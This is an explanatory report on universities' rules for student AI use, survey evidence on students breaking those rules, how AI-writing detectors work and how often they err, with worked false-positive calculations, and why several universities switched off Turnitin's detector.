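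A clear default also has to agree with the university's other documents, and Curtin University's does not entirely. The student guide requires students to declare their use of AI, but *GenAI use at Curtin*, a page updated for 2026, only *recommends* that they acknowledge it. The university stopped using its AI detector in 2026, and in its guide for teaching staff that year it calls prohibiting AI in unsupervised work "inadvisable" because nobody can reliably detect its use. Yet its default prohibits AI in every unsupervised essay unless the coordinator permits it. Western Australia also has a clear default, but Poudyal still recorded four indeterminate cases and three conflicts between documents there.

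Across all 20 universities, the binding rules did not mention AI in 100 of the 300 combinations, and guidance clarified 88 of those. Students therefore often needed the guidance to know what was allowed. However, guidance is a weaker basis for a penalty, because a panel still has to connect it to a binding rule, such as the one against unauthorized help.

Whether students disclosed their AI use changed few classifications. When the student who had AI rewrite her language stopped disclosing it, the classification stayed the same at 14 universities and became more restrictive at four. Declaring unauthorized help does not authorize it under a permission-based rule, and declaring AI use under a disclosure-based rule does not make it acceptable for AI to do most of the work. False declarations also changed few classifications, often because the rules already prohibited what the student was concealing.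 A dishonest student may well get a heavier penalty, but Poudyal did not study penalties.

The rules at 11 of the 20 universities didn't establish whether the disclosed outline was allowed if the assignment didn't mention AI, but all 20 universities prohibited it when the assignment banned AI. An instructor can therefore remove this uncertainty with a one-sentence ban. The study didn't test other instructions, and one such as "you may use AI for ideas" would leave more to interpret.

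The coding behind these numbers was shaky, which limits how far they can be trusted. The second coder, who worked without AI and could not see Poudyal's labels, agreed with Poudyal on only 57.3% of a sample of 75 classifications. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two coders always agree, was 0.395. Poudyal had used an AI agent to find evidence and propose classifications, and personally reviewed 201 of the combinations in a single day.

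Most disagreements were of two kinds. In 11, Poudyal saw a potential breach where the second coder saw a clear prohibition. In another 10, Poudyal found no answer where the second coder found conditional permission. The study may therefore overstate how often universities gave no answer. The gap between RMIT's 10 indeterminate cases and Curtin's one is probably too large for different coding to erase, but the exact percentages could easily change. Charles Darwin, Poudyal's own university, was one of the four with no indeterminate cases, and a coder less familiar with its rules might have found some.

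The coders' poor agreement on what the rules allowed may be evidence that the rules were unclear. The same two coders agreed 88% of the time on a narrower question, whether the student had met the disclosure requirements. Students have to decide what the rules allow without the codebook that the coders used.

### Defaults in Canada

Missing defaults are also a problem in Canada, not just Australia. *Silent on Code?* (Ho, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined the guidance of 13 Canadian polytechnics, which teach applied and job-related subjects, and 14 research universities, as it stood on October 1, 2026. Both groups left decisions to instructors but differed on what happened if an instructor had not made one.

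| Default | Polytechnics (13) | Research universities (14) |
|---|---|---|
| AI prohibited unless the instructor permits it | 8 | 4 |
| Instructor decides, no default | 4 | 9 |
| Not specified | 1 | 1 |

The four universities with a permission-based rule were Toronto, McMaster, British Columbia and Manitoba. McGill explicitly rejected any default, which works if every instructor states a rule but leaves students without one when an instructor forgets. All but one of the 27 institutions provided or expected syllabus statements on AI, but instructors don't always include them. At St. John Fisher, for example, some syllabi still lacked the statement the university had asked for.

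Ho and colleagues also looked for guidance on programming, where students' code editors may include a coding assistant. Twelve institutions mentioned code, usually in a list of things AI can produce, but none named a coding assistant or gave substantive advice on crediting generated code. A student in a programming course with no AI rule might find her university's default rule and still not know whether accepting an automatic completion counts as using AI.

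Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, retrieved the documents and did all the coding for this comparison, and no person independently recoded any institution. When the model reread the main documents of eight institutions, it matched its first results 88.4% of the time, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was right. Ho and colleagues also took at most four documents per institution, so they could have missed a default on some other page. Even so, it would take several errors in the same direction to close the gap of 9 universities to 4 polytechnics.

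### Asking, disclosing and hiding

A rule that requires permission is clear only to students who are willing to ask. Mehreen and colleagues found some reference to instructor approval or authority at all 101 American universities they studied. They then interviewed 20 students and 20 instructors about this and eight other common rules. One student chose not to ask for permission, partly because she might learn that she was not supposed to use AI while everyone else was using it. She also did not want to be "a tattletale". RMIT seems to have anticipated this worry, since it assures students twice in its guide that asking about AI is not an admission of guilt.

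Requiring students to get approval also burdens instructors. One instructor interviewed thought the rule was reasonable in principle but impractical in a class of 200. If every student asked about one assignment, the instructor would have to answer 200 messages, most of which a sentence in the assignment could have prevented.

The interviews also suggest that a rule's wording affects whether students are open about using AI. One common rule was "Passing off AI-generated content as your own constitutes academic dishonesty". A student discussing this rule admitted of AI, "I pretend not to use it", and expected instructors to think students who disclosed AI use were lazy and to mark them down. Another common rule made students accountable for inaccurate, biased or unethical AI output. Students largely accepted that responsibility, and several already checked the output. One student whose instructor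 had welcomed AI and asked only for correct citations treated disclosure as an ordinary part of the work.

Mehreen and colleagues conclude that a rule's wording can make students hide their use of AI or be more open about it. This is plausible, but the study was not an experiment and did not test two versions of the same rule. A ban on passing off AI text as one's own concerns authorship, while the accountability rule concerns errors, so a student could break either without breaking the other. Instructors who write friendly rules are probably also more relaxed about AI, so students may have been responding to the instructor rather than to the wording. A better test would randomly assign different wordings of the same rule to sections of one course and compare how many students disclosed their AI use.

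Students and instructors discussed disclosure more than any other rule. Students found a short statement easier than marking every AI-written passage or handing in a whole chat history, but several instructors thought they learned too little from these statements. A student who wrote "I used ChatGPT" might have used it to check spelling or to write most of the essay. To get useful disclosures, a university has to ask what the student used AI for, as RMIT's template does, though some students will find this more trouble.

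The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, found in its *Gen AI Survey 2026* (2026) that students in the United Kingdom, too, were particularly anxious about false accusations of cheating, and were still uncertain about what was acceptable. It recommended guidance for each assessment, which fits Poudyal's finding that only instructions on AI in the assignment itself were decisive everywhere.

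### What students did

The clearest figures on rule-breaking come from Harvard. In May 2026, the student newspaper The Crimson sent a survey to 1,714 members of the graduating class, and 680 (40%) responded, according to *The Graduating Class of 2026* (Robinson, Kettles and colleagues, 2026). In its section on academics, Lemann and Ory (2026) report that 33% of seniors had used AI for an assignment without the instructor's permission, about the same as in previous years. Of these students, 93% said they had not been discovered, 4.5% said they had been discovered but not disciplined, and 2.6% said they had been disciplined.

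If every respondent answered the question, about 224 seniors had broken an AI rule and about six had been disciplined. These numbers are small, and the survey probably misses some of the most serious cases, because students Harvard had suspended might not have been graduating that May. But even if several times as many rule-breakers had been disciplined, the risk of punishment would have been very low.

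The same seniors answered a general question about cheating, and only 25% reported having cheated in an academic context. So at least 8% of the class, about a quarter of those who had used AI without permission, did not report that use as cheating. Some may have answered carelessly. Others may have reasoned like a student whom Mehreen and colleagues interviewed. She had used AI in a course that prohibited it, but had never copied and pasted, and felt that the work was "still all my own". A clearer ban would change little for students like her, because they already know the rule but judge their work by a different standard.

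Other students do not know the rule. In a survey by The Williams Record, the student newspaper at Williams College in Massachusetts, 17% of respondents believed they had violated the college's honor code, and 33% did not know what its AI policies were. Students who do not know a rule can break it without realizing it, so surveys like this one, which measure how many students think they have broken a rule, undercount violations most where the rules are least known.

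The most blatant uses of AI were less common in a national survey. Dartmouth (2026) surveyed 1,003 American college students in September 2026 and weighted the results to represent the country. Eight percent said they copied and pasted AI text with little editing, and 11% said they used AI to find answers to problem sets. These figures are compatible with the 33% at Harvard because the surveys asked different questions. The Crimson asked whether students had ever used AI when it wasn't permitted, which could mean once in four years, while Dartmouth asked about particular habits, whether or not a rule prohibited them.

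Students in this national sample thought their peers misused AI much more than they did themselves. Half believed that other students pasted in AI text with little editing. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) call such gaps striking in their working paper on the survey, *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*. Students may be understating their own misuse, overestimating everyone else's, or both. The belief matters even if it is wrong. Seventy percent said AI had made take-home work unfair, and 39% felt they had to use AI because their peers did. A student who thinks that half her class ignores the rule may feel that following it puts her at a disadvantage.

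Students who report less AI use for themselves than they believe is normal among their peers are not always being dishonest. The Hechinger Report covered a survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, in which 60% said they used AI and 90% believed that the average student did. If 60% of students do use AI, then the average student is a user and the 90% were right. The 60% measures how many students reported using AI, while the 90% measures how many held a belief about the average student, so the 30-point difference does not measure underreporting.

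Some groups of students are also more likely to comply than others. For their 2025 paper *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes surveyed students at a selective American college, where more than 80% used AI for academic work. They found that policies can influence how much students use AI, but warned that uneven compliance could put some groups at a disadvantage. If AI improves grades, a ban that only some students obey helps those who ignore it. A University of California researcher told Kapoor that, in another survey, students who used AI more often also misused it more, though the survey could not show which caused which.

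### Why Turnitin's figures do not count violations

Detection software can produce much larger samples than surveys and does not depend on students' honesty. Turnitin's AI detector found some AI writing in 53.6% of Australian university submissions from October 2025 to April 2026, according to an article by Amara Atif and Meena Jha on the University of Technology Sydney's website. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) reports that 10.2% of submissions in Australia scored above 80% AI, compared with 9.8% in the United Kingdom and 19.4% in the United States. The Australian sample contained 3.1 million submissions.

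The 53.6% does not measure how much Australian work broke a rule, because the detector flags AI writing whether or not the instructor allowed it. Atif and Jha point out that a high score may reflect use that the student disclosed. Turnitin made the same reservation about its first results. In July 2023 it announced that 3.3% of 65 million papers contained at least 80% AI writing, but added that whether this was acceptable "is determined by educators themselves", according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023).

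The figure can also leave out violations. If a student gets an outline from ChatGPT against her instructor's ban but writes every sentence herself, there is no AI text to detect. The sample includes only Australian coursework submitted through Turnitin's AI detector, and Curtin's work dropped out halfway through the period. The detector can also miss AI text or flag text that a student wrote.

To calculate a rate of rule-breaking from such scores, someone would have to match each paper with the rule for its assignment and anything the student had declared. Poudyal's results suggest that matching papers with rules would often fail, since many combinations of conduct and university had no definite answer.

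For the same reason, the figures cannot support more comforting conclusions. Borek (2026), a senior director at Turnitin, argues in *The integrity panic is bigger than the problem* that heavy, inappropriate use of AI is still a minority behavior. The Australian scores do suggest that heavy use is uncommon, but they don't measure how much of the heavy or lighter use was inappropriate.

The American scores are also hard to reconcile with what students report. Almost one submission in five scored above 80% AI, while 8% of students admitted to pasting in AI text with little editing. Heavy users may hand in more AI-written work than others, or they may edit it enough to answer no to the survey question but not enough to lower the score. Students may also understate their use, and the detector may overstate it. Without a check on both the survey answers and the detector, nobody can tell how much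 each explanation contributes.

Students appear to use AI where instructors most often object to it. In Turnitin's data, 43% of students used AI mainly while drafting and 18% while proofreading, according to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026). In the Texas syllabi that Chirikov studied, most policies that mentioned drafting or revising prohibited AI for it. The two sources cover different students, so they show only that the most common restriction is on the most common use.

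### Whether the rules affected learning

Instructors restricted AI mainly to protect learning, but the Universities of Wisconsin study, *Does AI Policy Matter for Learning?*, found no link between stricter policies and greater learning, even though violations could bring severe penalties. Policies also did not differ systematically between groups of instructors, except by gender. The study calls these results reassuring because they give no sign that varied rules put some students at a disadvantage.

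That conclusion rests on instructors' reports about their students, not on a common test. An instructor who judges students by their essays may mistake ChatGPT's work for their understanding. If students in permissive courses learned less but handed in better work, the two effects could cancel out in instructors' reports, and the policies would seem to make no difference.

Whether students followed the rules also matters. If they did, the choice between allowing and forbidding AI seems to have had little effect on learning. If many used AI regardless of the rules, strict and permissive courses were much alike in practice, and comparing them shows little about how AI affects learning. The second explanation is at least as likely as the first, given the instructors' suspicions and the third of Harvard's seniors who admitted to at least one violation. A supervised test at the end of each course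 would help distinguish the two explanations, because it would measure what students in strict and permissive courses could do without AI.

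## AI detectors and what their error rates mean

An AI detector uses only the text of an essay, comparing its patterns with those of known human and AI writing. Turnitin's score is the percentage of the text that AI seems to have written, so a score of 60% does not mean a 60% chance that the student used AI. Other detectors give a probability that AI wrote the text, or a verdict such as "human", "mixed" or "AI".

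### How detectors work

One method measures how predictable the words are. Given the start of a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After "The committee reached a", the word "decision" is likely and "volcano" is not. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, while people more often choose unlikely ones. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of N words is:

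perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives word i, given the words before it. If every word has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. It rises to 50 if each probability is one in fifty, and the text looks more human. According to Epoch AI, a research organization, the detector GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much the predictability varies across the text.

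The other method is to train a classifier. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes collecting human-written texts, having various language models write on the same topics, and training another language model to tell the two groups apart. The classifier learns from the examples which features matter, so nobody has to specify them. The commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai are also trained classifiers. Pangram's maker attributes its low false positive rate to "hard-negative mining", which is searching for human texts that the classifier mistakes for AI writing and training it further on them.

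Each method has its own weakness. A measure of predictability can misclassify plain or conventional writing as AI-generated. OpenAI gave the extreme example of a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whether a person or an AI writes it. A classifier can fail on writing that is very different from its training texts. OpenAI warned that its own classifier could be extremely confident in a wrong answer about such writing, so a very high score does not guarantee that the detector is right.

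### The threshold

Someone has to decide how high a score must be before the detector flags a text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define the two error rates in terms of this threshold. If s is the score and τ the threshold, then:

false positive rate = P(s ≥ τ, given that a person wrote the text)

false negative rate = P(s < τ, given that AI wrote the text)

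Raising the threshold cannot increase the false positive rate or reduce the false negative rate. In Jabarian and Imas's test, at a threshold of 0.1, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.1% of human passages and missed 0.45% of passages written by GPT-4.1. At a threshold of 0.9, it flagged no human passages but missed 1.6% of the GPT-4.1 passages.

Raising a detector's threshold does not always reduce false positives. GPTZero's false positive rate in the same test was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, because the human-written passages it wrongly flagged all scored at least 0.9. An instructor who acted only on scores of 0.9 or higher would have accused as many innocent writers as one who acted on scores of 0.1 or higher.

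Turnitin chose to let its detector miss some AI writing so that it would wrongly flag less human writing. In *Testing Turnitin's New AI Detector*, Drozdowski quotes Annie Chechitelli, the company's chief product officer, as estimating that the software found about 85% of AI writing and missed about 15% to keep false positives under 1%.

### How many flags are wrong

An instructor cannot work out from the error rates alone how likely it is that a flagged essay is the student's own work, because that also depends on how many of the essays AI wrote. People easily confuse this likelihood with an error rate. Turnitin had advertised its detector as 98% accurate, for example, and a technologist at Johns Hopkins University told Drozdowski that this meant "a 1 in 50 chance that it is human".

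Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays, AI wrote 10% of them, and the detector catches 85% of those. It correctly flags 850 of the 1,000 AI-written essays. The number of wrong flags depends on how often it flags the 9,000 essays that students wrote themselves.

| False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 850 | 360 | 29.8% |
| 1% | 850 | 90 | 9.6% |
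| 0.1% | 850 | 9 | 1.0% |

A false positive rate of 1% sounds negligible, yet almost one flag in ten falls on a student who wrote the essay. At 4% it is three in ten. In general, if AI wrote a share p of the essays, the detector catches a share c of those, and the false positive rate is f, then:

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp]

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 essays, catching 85% of those written by AI and wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. If AI wrote 1% of the essays, the detector would produce 85 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. If AI wrote 30%, it would produce 2,550 correct flags and 70 wrong ones. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation, which Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) repeats. For a detector that catches 90% of AI text with the same false positive rate, the chance that a flag is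 correct ranges from under 50% to over 95%, depending on how many students used AI.

Universities do not know what share of essays AI wrote, as Bassett and colleagues point out. But the chance that AI wrote a flagged essay falls below 50% only if that share is about 1% or less. This is hard to reconcile with 2026 surveys, in which 8% of American students admitted to pasting in AI text with little editing. So low a share is more realistic for a class in which almost nobody uses AI, perhaps because the students draft their essays in front of the instructor.

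Even a low false positive rate produces many errors when a university checks every paper. Vanderbilt submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. When it explained why it was switching off the AI detector, it calculated that a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 750 wrong flags (Vanderbilt University, 2023). The estimate treats every paper as human-written, which is reasonable because ChatGPT came out only a month before the year ended. Turnitin gave its false positive rate as "less than 1%", so the real number could have been lower.

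A student's risk of being falsely flagged builds up over a degree. If she submits 40 essays, all her own work, and the detector has a 1% chance of flagging each one, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If the chance per essay were 0.1%, it would be about 4%.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they probably are not, because a student's essays resemble one another. Suppose 1,000 honest students write 40 essays each. A 1% error rate produces 400 wrong flags. If the errors are independent, about 330 students get at least one. If the errors depend entirely on writing style, the detector flags only 10 students, but it flags every essay they write. Real detectors presumably fall somewhere in between. A panel should therefore be wary of treating a second flag on the same student as confirmation of the first, since her style may have caused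 both.

### Turnitin's own figures

About 4% of the sentences that Turnitin highlights as AI-written are by a person, according to the company's May 2023 update (Turnitin, 2023). The 4% in the table is not its false positive rate for essays. More than half of these wrongly highlighted sentences are directly next to real AI writing, and only a tenth are nowhere near any. Turnitin's figure therefore mostly describes essays that mix human and AI text, in which the software misjudges where one ends and the other begins. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, Chechitelli advises instructors to use highlighted sentences to start a conversation rather than to draw a conclusion.

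Turnitin gave a false positive rate of less than 1% for whole essays in which its software finds more than 20% AI writing, based partly on a test of 800,000 academic texts from before ChatGPT. It found that lower scores were wrong more often and began to mark them with an asterisk. Since July 2024 it has shown no number for scores from 1% to 19%, according to Mount Royal. The company acknowledged in 2023 that results in real use differed from those in its laboratory. It raised the minimum length of a document from 150 to 300 words and changed how it treated opening and closing sentences, which had produced more false positives.

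### The evidence in 2023

Early detectors often had much higher error rates than Turnitin reported for its own. OpenAI released its classifier on January 31, 2023, and warned against using it as the main basis for a decision. On a set of deliberately difficult English texts, it caught 26% of the AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of the human writing. At those rates, it would correctly flag 260 of the 10,000 essays in the example above and wrongly flag 810, so about three-quarters of the flagged students would be innocent. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023, because of its low accuracy.

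The most influential finding was that detectors often mistake the work of second-language writers for AI output. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, but only about 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

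Liang and colleagues attributed the difference to perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict each next word more easily. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable. The 18 TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. Liang and colleagues also examined 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors in countries where English is not the native language were more predictable, even after controlling for the papers' review scores. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* observes that such detectors mistake the habits of a careful multilingual student for those of a machine.

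A low average error rate can hide a high rate in one group. Suppose a fifth of students write in a second language and face a 4% false positive rate, while the rest face 0.25%. The overall rate is only 1%. But over 40 essays, again assuming independent errors, a student in the first group would have about an 80% chance of at least one false flag, compared with under 10% for any other student.

The 61% figure is a poor guide to other detectors' error rates. The TOEFL essays were few and came from one Chinese website, and the comparison group differed in age and task as well as language. Most of the seven detectors also relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019.

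Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, compared 14 tools, including Turnitin. Nine researchers each prepared six texts: one they wrote in English, one they wrote in another language and then machine-translated, and four from ChatGPT, two of which a person or a program then altered. Every tool classified fewer than 80% of the 54 texts correctly, and Weber-Wulff and colleagues concluded that the tools were neither accurate nor reliable.

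The detectors' main error was classifying AI text as human. On average, they correctly classified 94% of the texts people wrote in English, but only about two-thirds of the unaltered ChatGPT texts and far fewer of the altered ones. Turnitin was the most accurate overall, at 76%. All 13 of its errors were missed AI texts, and it flagged none of the 18 texts by people, including the nine that software had translated.

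An accuracy figure is easily misread because it combines errors that harm innocent students with errors that let others go unpunished. As late as August 2026, Mount Royal's advisory cited the under-80% result as evidence about false positives and mentioned that Turnitin was among the tools, although Turnitin had produced no false positives in that study. Still, 18 texts are too few to show that Turnitin's false positive rate is low. By a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence, when a test finds no errors in n texts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 17% for 18 texts.

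### Later detectors

By 2025 the best commercial detectors made far fewer errors. Jabarian and Imas tested three of them, along with an open-source detector based on a language model called RoBERTa, on 1,992 human-written passages. These were news articles, blog posts, product reviews, restaurant reviews, novel excerpts and résumés, all from before 2020. Four AI models wrote a counterpart to each passage. With the threshold at 0.5, the results were:

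| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The RoBERTa detector flagged nearly everything as AI-written, so its low rate of missed AI text doesn't show that it could tell AI text from human text. Its makers had trained it on GPT-2 output.

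Jabarian and Imas suggest that, to compare detectors fairly, an institution should first set the highest false positive rate it will accept, which they call a policy cap. It then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay under the cap and compares how much AI text each one misses. At a cap of 0.5%, Pangram was the only detector that complied without losing much of its ability to find AI text. A cap is more meaningful than a rule such as "investigate scores above 50%", because the same score means different things in different detectors. However, an institution can only set the threshold correctly if it has the right kind of human-written texts to test it on.

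Epoch AI ran a similar test with the versions available in June 2026. It used 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. The detectors caught almost all the AI text that came from a short, plain request. When the AI imitated a particular author's style, they missed 10% to 18% of the text, and all three did worst on scientific writing.

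By the same rule of thumb, a detector that made no errors in 495 passages could still have a true error rate of up to 0.6%, or somewhat more, since each author contributed five passages. Other studies narrow the range for Pangram. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) found no false flags by Pangram or GPTZero in 200 human texts. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, which puts its true rate of false flags for such texts at no more than about 0.11%. But it missed between 27% and 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts, depending on the field, and the share it missed varied strongly with the AI model used.

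A detector's error rate applies to one version of the software, at one threshold, on one kind of writing. Originality.ai flagged about two of the 1,992 passages in Jabarian and Imas's test, where half the passages were excerpts from novels, but 16 of the 165 passages of fiction in Epoch AI's test. The novels dated from before 2000, while Epoch AI used published short stories, and the software may have changed between the two tests.

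### Student essays and Turnitin

Universities that judged detectors on 2023 evidence would view Pangram or GPTZero differently today. But neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI tested student essays or Turnitin, the detector built into software that many universities already use. Novelists and scientists also write with more variety than a first-year student answering a set question.

The closest evidence comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), in which Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy. It flagged as AI-written virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. They also found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. This is good evidence that detectors need not have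 the bias Liang and colleagues found. However, the applicants probably wrote better English than many undergraduates, and the result covers only GPTZero's high-confidence verdicts.

Second-language writers may still face a higher risk elsewhere. In *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing*, Za'rour and Altakhaineh (2026) studied the papers of one author whose work detectors had repeatedly flagged. They built two simple simulations of a detector, which flagged 62% and 38% of the papers. These percentages don't measure Turnitin's error rate, because the simulations are not commercial products. But the case is consistent with detectors repeatedly flagging the same people wrongly.

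There is still little independent evidence on Turnitin, and the product keeps changing. Turnitin's *AI writing detection model* records an update in February 2026 that was meant to catch more AI text while keeping false positives low. When the company improved its Spanish-language model that May, it did not rescore earlier reports. Two identical Spanish essays could therefore have different scores if one was submitted before the update and the other after.

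Bassett and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a university usually has no independent way to find out whether AI wrote a flagged essay, whereas a doctor can often confirm a positive screening test with another examination. Researchers can test detectors on texts from before ChatGPT, which are almost certainly human, but students who now read AI writing every day may have begun to write more like it. Bassett and colleagues conclude that the existing tests provide no basis for estimating how often false accusations happen. That conclusion is too strong, because a detector that flags almost no human writing of several kinds is unlikely to flag a large share of another. A university could still measure how often a detector wrongly flags its current students by running it on essays they had typed under supervision.

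Running an essay through several detectors does not solve the problem either, because they can share a weakness. All seven detectors in Liang and colleagues' study wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 TOEFL essays as AI-written, when independent errors would have produced about three such essays at most. Detectors can also disagree with each other. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero gave different results for 118 of 1,000 articles, usually because Pangram found AI writing where GPTZero did not.

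Human judgment is not obviously safer than detection software. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to guess which essays AI had written. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero classified about a third as not AI-written. This comparison assumes GPTZero was right, but an instructor who goes by instinct instead of software could easily accuse more innocent students than a good detector would.

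### Allowed and forbidden use

Even a detector that never flagged human writing as AI could not show whether a student had broken a rule. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts. Neither flagged any of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model polished the prose of every abstract, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the new versions, depending on the detector and when the abstracts were published. They also flagged most of the abstracts that the model had written from scratch, so a flag could not show whether AI had polished an abstract or written it.

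Karr and colleagues describe the flags on polished abstracts as a false positive risk. The detectors were technically right, because AI had reworded the text. Whether the author deserved suspicion depends on the rule about AI rewriting, and the universities in Poudyal's study disagreed about it even when the student declared it. Students may not realize they have used AI this way. Turnitin acknowledges that its detector will probably flag text from the generative features of the writing assistant Grammarly, and Mount Royal notes that most students cannot easily tell those features from its grammar checks.

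Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap on false positives in education, partly because they expect that detectors would then rarely flag writing that had light help from a program like Grammarly. Karr and colleagues' results offer little support for this. On the more recent abstracts, raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of AI-polished versions it flagged only from 85% to 80%. But their AI model had reworded whole abstracts, and they did not test whether correcting a few commas would also trigger a flag.

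## Why universities adopted detectors and then dropped them

Many universities got an AI detector without choosing one, because Turnitin, which they already used to check for plagiarism, added an AI score to its software in April 2023. Turnitin (2023) had announced on February 13 that the feature could arrive as early as April. The company said that in its laboratory the detector identified 97% of text written by ChatGPT and GPT-3, with a false positive rate below 1%. Universities could not check these figures before the release because, according to the Australian Catholic University (ACU, 2023), none of them had access to the detector.

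### A new score in familiar software

In its launch statement of April 4, Turnitin (2023) said that more than 10,700 institutions would be able to use the score and that existing users did not have to do anything to get it, so a university that was already a customer adopted a detector by default. Bournemouth University in England was still deciding how its policy on academic offenses should cover AI when Turnitin announced that it would switch on the feature for every customer that did not opt out. The university opted out, explaining in *Turnitin’s new AI writing detection capability* that giving staff the scores without a policy on how to respond would put them in a very difficult position.

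Some universities could not turn off Turnitin's AI detector themselves when it launched. Vanderbilt had less than 24 hours' notice and at first no way to disable it. Neither Colorado State University nor its instructors could turn it off, so the university joined other American universities in asking to be on Turnitin's "suppression list", according to its *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool*. In the United Kingdom, UCISA, a membership body for technology in education, worked with Turnitin to get universities a temporary opt-out, Techzine reported. The day after the launch, McMahon and Hutt (2023) announced that the University of Manchester had opted out "along with the majority of UK universities".

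The main objections were public from the first day. On April 4 the University of British Columbia declined to enable the detector because it had not had time for its normal vetting. UBC (2023) also objected that nobody outside Turnitin had tested the detector's accuracy, that its bias against particular groups was unknown, that instructors had no source to compare a flagged passage with, and that students could not see their own results. Turnitin had trained the detector on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 was already out. UBC reviewed its decision that summer and kept it, according to its *Winter 2023 Update* (2023).

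Other universities switched the detector on deliberately. At Ulster University in Northern Ireland, some academics had begun uploading students' work to detectors they found online, and a few paid for their own subscriptions. Many members of Ulster's AI working group were uneasy about detection, and the university's AI experts warned that students could easily evade it. The group still chose to experiment before making a final decision. Ulster University's *Turnitin AI Detection* argues that the tool is very difficult to test at scale without enabling it. That is a fair argument for a trial, but the trial used current students' work, and their instructors could see the scores.

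Turnitin told Campus Technology that almost 98% of its customer institutions had enabled the detector by July 2023. The British opt-outs are compatible with this figure because British universities are a small part of Turnitin's customers. Turnitin had switched the feature on for customers that did nothing, so the figure does not measure how many institutions had decided in favor of detection.

Instructors now had a percentage next to each essay, often before their university had told them what to do with it. The University of Melbourne introduced the detector that April. *The Algorithm on Trial*, an article in the student union's publication Farrago, reports that the union's advocacy service recalls "a lot of panic" in the following months and says many allegations rested solely on the score. If so, a product setting had in effect become the standard for accusing a student.

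### Six universities that switched it off

Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023, after several months of testing it and meeting with the company. Besides estimating 750 wrong flags, Vanderbilt objected that Turnitin did not say which patterns common in AI writing its software looked for. Buying a different detector would mean giving student work to another company whose privacy practices the university did not know. Vanderbilt also doubted that detection could work at all as AI improved. It announced the decision in the university's name, without crediting a committee. It advised instructors instead to tell students early what they could do with AI, set more writing in class, compare suspicious essays with a student's earlier work, and talk to the student.

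The University of Waterloo, in Canada, decided to drop its detector almost two years later. It consulted associate deans, the offices that run work placements, and a steering committee on educational technology. The university's *Waterloo discontinuing the use of AI detection tool Turnitin.com* (2025) announced the decision on May 5, 2025, and the university turned the detector off that September. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* lists the reasons as unreliability, bias against second-language writers, and the cost in US dollars. In tests by the university's technology staff, the detector scored human writing as 100% AI more than once. These results don't give an error rate without the number of texts tested.

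Waterloo also concluded that no product on the market could effectively identify AI writing. It relied partly on the 2023 study by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, but the later tests by Jabarian and Imas do not support such a broad claim. Waterloo told instructors to redesign their assessments and teach students about AI and integrity.

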